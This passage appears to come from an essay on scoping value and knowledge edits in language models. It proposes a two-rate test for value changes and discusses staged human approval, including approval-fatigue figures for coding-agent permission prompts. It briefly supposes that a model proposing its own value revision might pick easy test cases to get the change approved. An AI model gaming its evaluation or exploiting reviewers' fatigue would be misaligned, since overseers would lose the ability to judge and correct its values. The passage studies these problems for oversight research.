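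One of their experiments changed attitudes instead of facts. After an edit such as "Topic: vaccines. Sentiment: positive", a small chatbot that had expressed distrust of vaccines praised them and talked about vaccinating its children. The scope of the edit was its topic. If someone edited the man's attitude to dog fighting this way, the pig farm would fall outside the scope, because the edit contains no reason that could also apply to it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous, and they define it through examples labelled by people or programs. A scope classifier can then enforce a boundary that someone else has to choose.

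Later editing methods have kept the aim. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (2026) extends it to models that handle images, so that a correction applies to other images within its scope but not to unrelated ones. However, in a comparison after long sequences of edits, *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) reports that SERAC scored 0.72 for making the edits in a question-answering task, but only 0.31 for retaining what the model could do before.

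In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) found that many common benchmarks could not have revealed a bad classifier. Singh ran every action an editing system could take on 1,689 test questions, including ignoring the stored edits. Ignoring them was never the only correct choice, because every question asked for an edited fact. A system that always applied an edit therefore did exactly as well as one with a perfect classifier. When Singh removed the relevant edit from memory for half of the questions, the system with the perfect classifier did 4.2 percentage points better. A test that contains only covered cases has the same flaw, since a model that changes its answer to every question will pass it.

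Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, applied the idea of scope to general instructions about behaviour, such as not using emojis in emails to one's boss. For each instruction, they generated prompts it applies to and prompts that only seem related, and added unrelated prompts from an existing collection. Their method, C3PO, uses preference pairs to teach the new behaviour where the instruction applies and trains the model to keep its old replies on the other prompts. The table shows average results over 100 instructions.

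| Method | Adherence gained where the instruction applies | Change where it does not | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction placed in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Preference pairs alone | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

The combined score is the average of the first number and one minus the second. A model that ignored every instruction would score $(0+1)/2=0.5$, higher than the model trained on preference pairs alone, so reporting the two numbers separately is safer.

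### The two-rate test

The same two measurements can test a change of values. Let $C$ be the cases that people have sorted as covered, $U$ the cases they have sorted as not covered, and $S$ the spread, as before. The two rates are

$$\text{covered rate}=\frac{|S\cap C|}{|C|},\qquad \text{uncovered rate}=\frac{|S\cap U|}{|U|}.$$

A change should count in a covered case only if it goes in the direction the reason supports, while any change counts in an uncovered case. Suppose developers have trained three models to care about animals' suffering, and have a list of 20 covered and 20 uncovered cases that none of the models judged wrongly for some other reason before the training.

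| Model | Covered cases changed | Uncovered cases changed | Covered rate | Uncovered rate | What the rates suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 3 | 70% | 15% | reasoned revision |
| B | 18 | 15 | 90% | 75% | excess spread |
| C | 3 | 0 | 15% | 0% | shortfall |

Model B changed in the most covered cases, so it would score best on a test with only covered cases. Model C would score best on a test of side effects alone. Subtracting the rate of change in uncovered cases from the rate in covered cases gives 55 points for A and 15 for both B and C, although B and C went wrong in opposite ways. B needs examples of where the reason stops applying, and C needs help in applying it.

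With 20 cases of each kind, the rates are imprecise. If the cases are random draws from a larger pool, a standard 95% interval is about 48% to 85% for model A's covered rate and 5% to 36% for its uncovered rate. Model C's zero is compatible with a true rate of 16%. Results also vary between training runs. Ye and colleagues found that some of their data sets did not produce the same side effect when they trained on them again, so a developer should repeat the training and include a copy trained on unrelated text. If that copy also changes in three uncovered cases, the reason did not cause model A's three changes.

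Even with better statistics, we could not tell from the rates whether the reason is a good one or whether model A followed it. If most of the covered cases involve cages, A may have learned to disapprove of cages, and only paired cases that separate cages from suffering would reveal this. Model C may have found real defeaters in the 17 covered cases where it stayed the same. Model B may have accepted a second, wider reason that its developers never stated.

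The rates also weight all cases equally, so Model A's three mistakes would count the same whether they were all mild disapproval of unlicensed dogs or included advice to break into laboratories. Counting changed verdicts misses cases like that of the hungry family, where the verdict stays the same but the margin narrows. A graded score like the one Liu and colleagues used could detect that change.

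### When a model proposes its own revision

In the examples so far, developers have chosen the change. Suppose instead that a model which advises farmers proposes giving more weight to animals' suffering, because suffering is bad for whoever suffers. Its developers could train a copy with this change and run the two-rate test on it before it advises anyone.

The model should state its reason, the reach it expects and the defeaters it accepts, but it should not write all the cases. A model that has overlooked the shrimps in its reasoning will probably overlook them in its test too, and it may choose easy cases to get the change approved. Developers also have blind spots and motives. If they like bacon, they may sort the pig farm as not covered and count the model's correct judgement as excess spread. It would be better for several people, including farmers and critics of the proposal, to write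 cases independently and treat those they sort differently as unresolved. The model can also sort a sample without seeing their answers. If its answers differ greatly from theirs, the model and the people understand the reason differently, and they can discuss this before any training.

The reason, the known defeaters and a few example cases can be public. The remaining cases should stay hidden from the model and from whoever prepares the training data, since training on them would raise the scores without showing that the model can apply the reason to new cases. This matters most for uncovered cases that resemble covered ones. A model can easily learn to leave unlicensed dogs alone as a separate rule. It would then pass that item but still condemn unregistered horses. Outsiders cannot check whether hidden cases were sorted fairly, so the developers could publish each set after using it and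 write a new one for the next test.

### Approving one extension at a time

Even if the model passes, people might want staged approval, in which they approve each extension of its new value before it takes effect. They might first let it object to dog fights and cock fights, then to cages on farms, and then to the treatment of shrimp. The hard question is whether people should have to approve an extension that the reason for the change already covers.

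One argument for pausing is that people who accepted the reason may come to doubt it once they see that it covers farms, and a pause lets them reconsider before thousands of farmers receive different advice. Even when the reason does cover a case, the model may be badly wrong about the facts or about how much each consideration matters. For example, it may overestimate what pigs feel in a certain kind of stall, or give too little weight to a farmer's livelihood. A small extension reveals such mistakes while they are still easy to correct.

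Staged approval needs a way to hold a change back. Ordinary training may extend a value to farms before anyone has approved it, and then people can only decide whether to release the model. A system like SERAC could keep the revision separate and apply it only to approved cases. In Singh's system, withdrawing an edit means deleting a row from a table. But the protection depends on how accurately the classifier identifies approved cases, and the errors Mitchell and colleagues found were concentrated near the boundary, where an extension begins.

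The main practical objection is that people stop paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among programmers who must approve each command before its coding agent runs it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone proves little, since most commands are probably safe. Stronger evidence comes second-hand from the blog Hyrax, which reports that human reviewers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier caught 89% throughout a comparable test. Approving a command is a different task from judging a moral argument, but a person facing the fortieth question about livestock might well stop paying attention too.

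Staged approval can also protect the views people already hold. If the townspeople enjoy bacon and never approve the extension to farms, the model will go on condemning dog fights and excusing cages, and its failure to extend the change will look like caution. Requiring approval for every case the reason covers would treat the townspeople's habits as a defeater. It would also be unfair to the pigs, who have the most at stake and no say in the decision.

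Approving whole stages seems better than approving single cases. According to the same Hyrax report, users reject 39% of the coding agent's plans but approve nearly all of its individual commands. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. A stage such as "cages on farms" could be presented with its reason, both rates and the most doubtful cases, so that people have something specific to reject. They could reserve stage approval for extensions that affect many people or are hard to undo, and check a random sample of the rest.

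People should also be able to withhold permission without changing the record of what the reason covers. The model could say openly that its reason seems to apply to the farm and still give its old advice until people approve the new advice. The farm should stay on the list of covered cases unless people can name a defeater.
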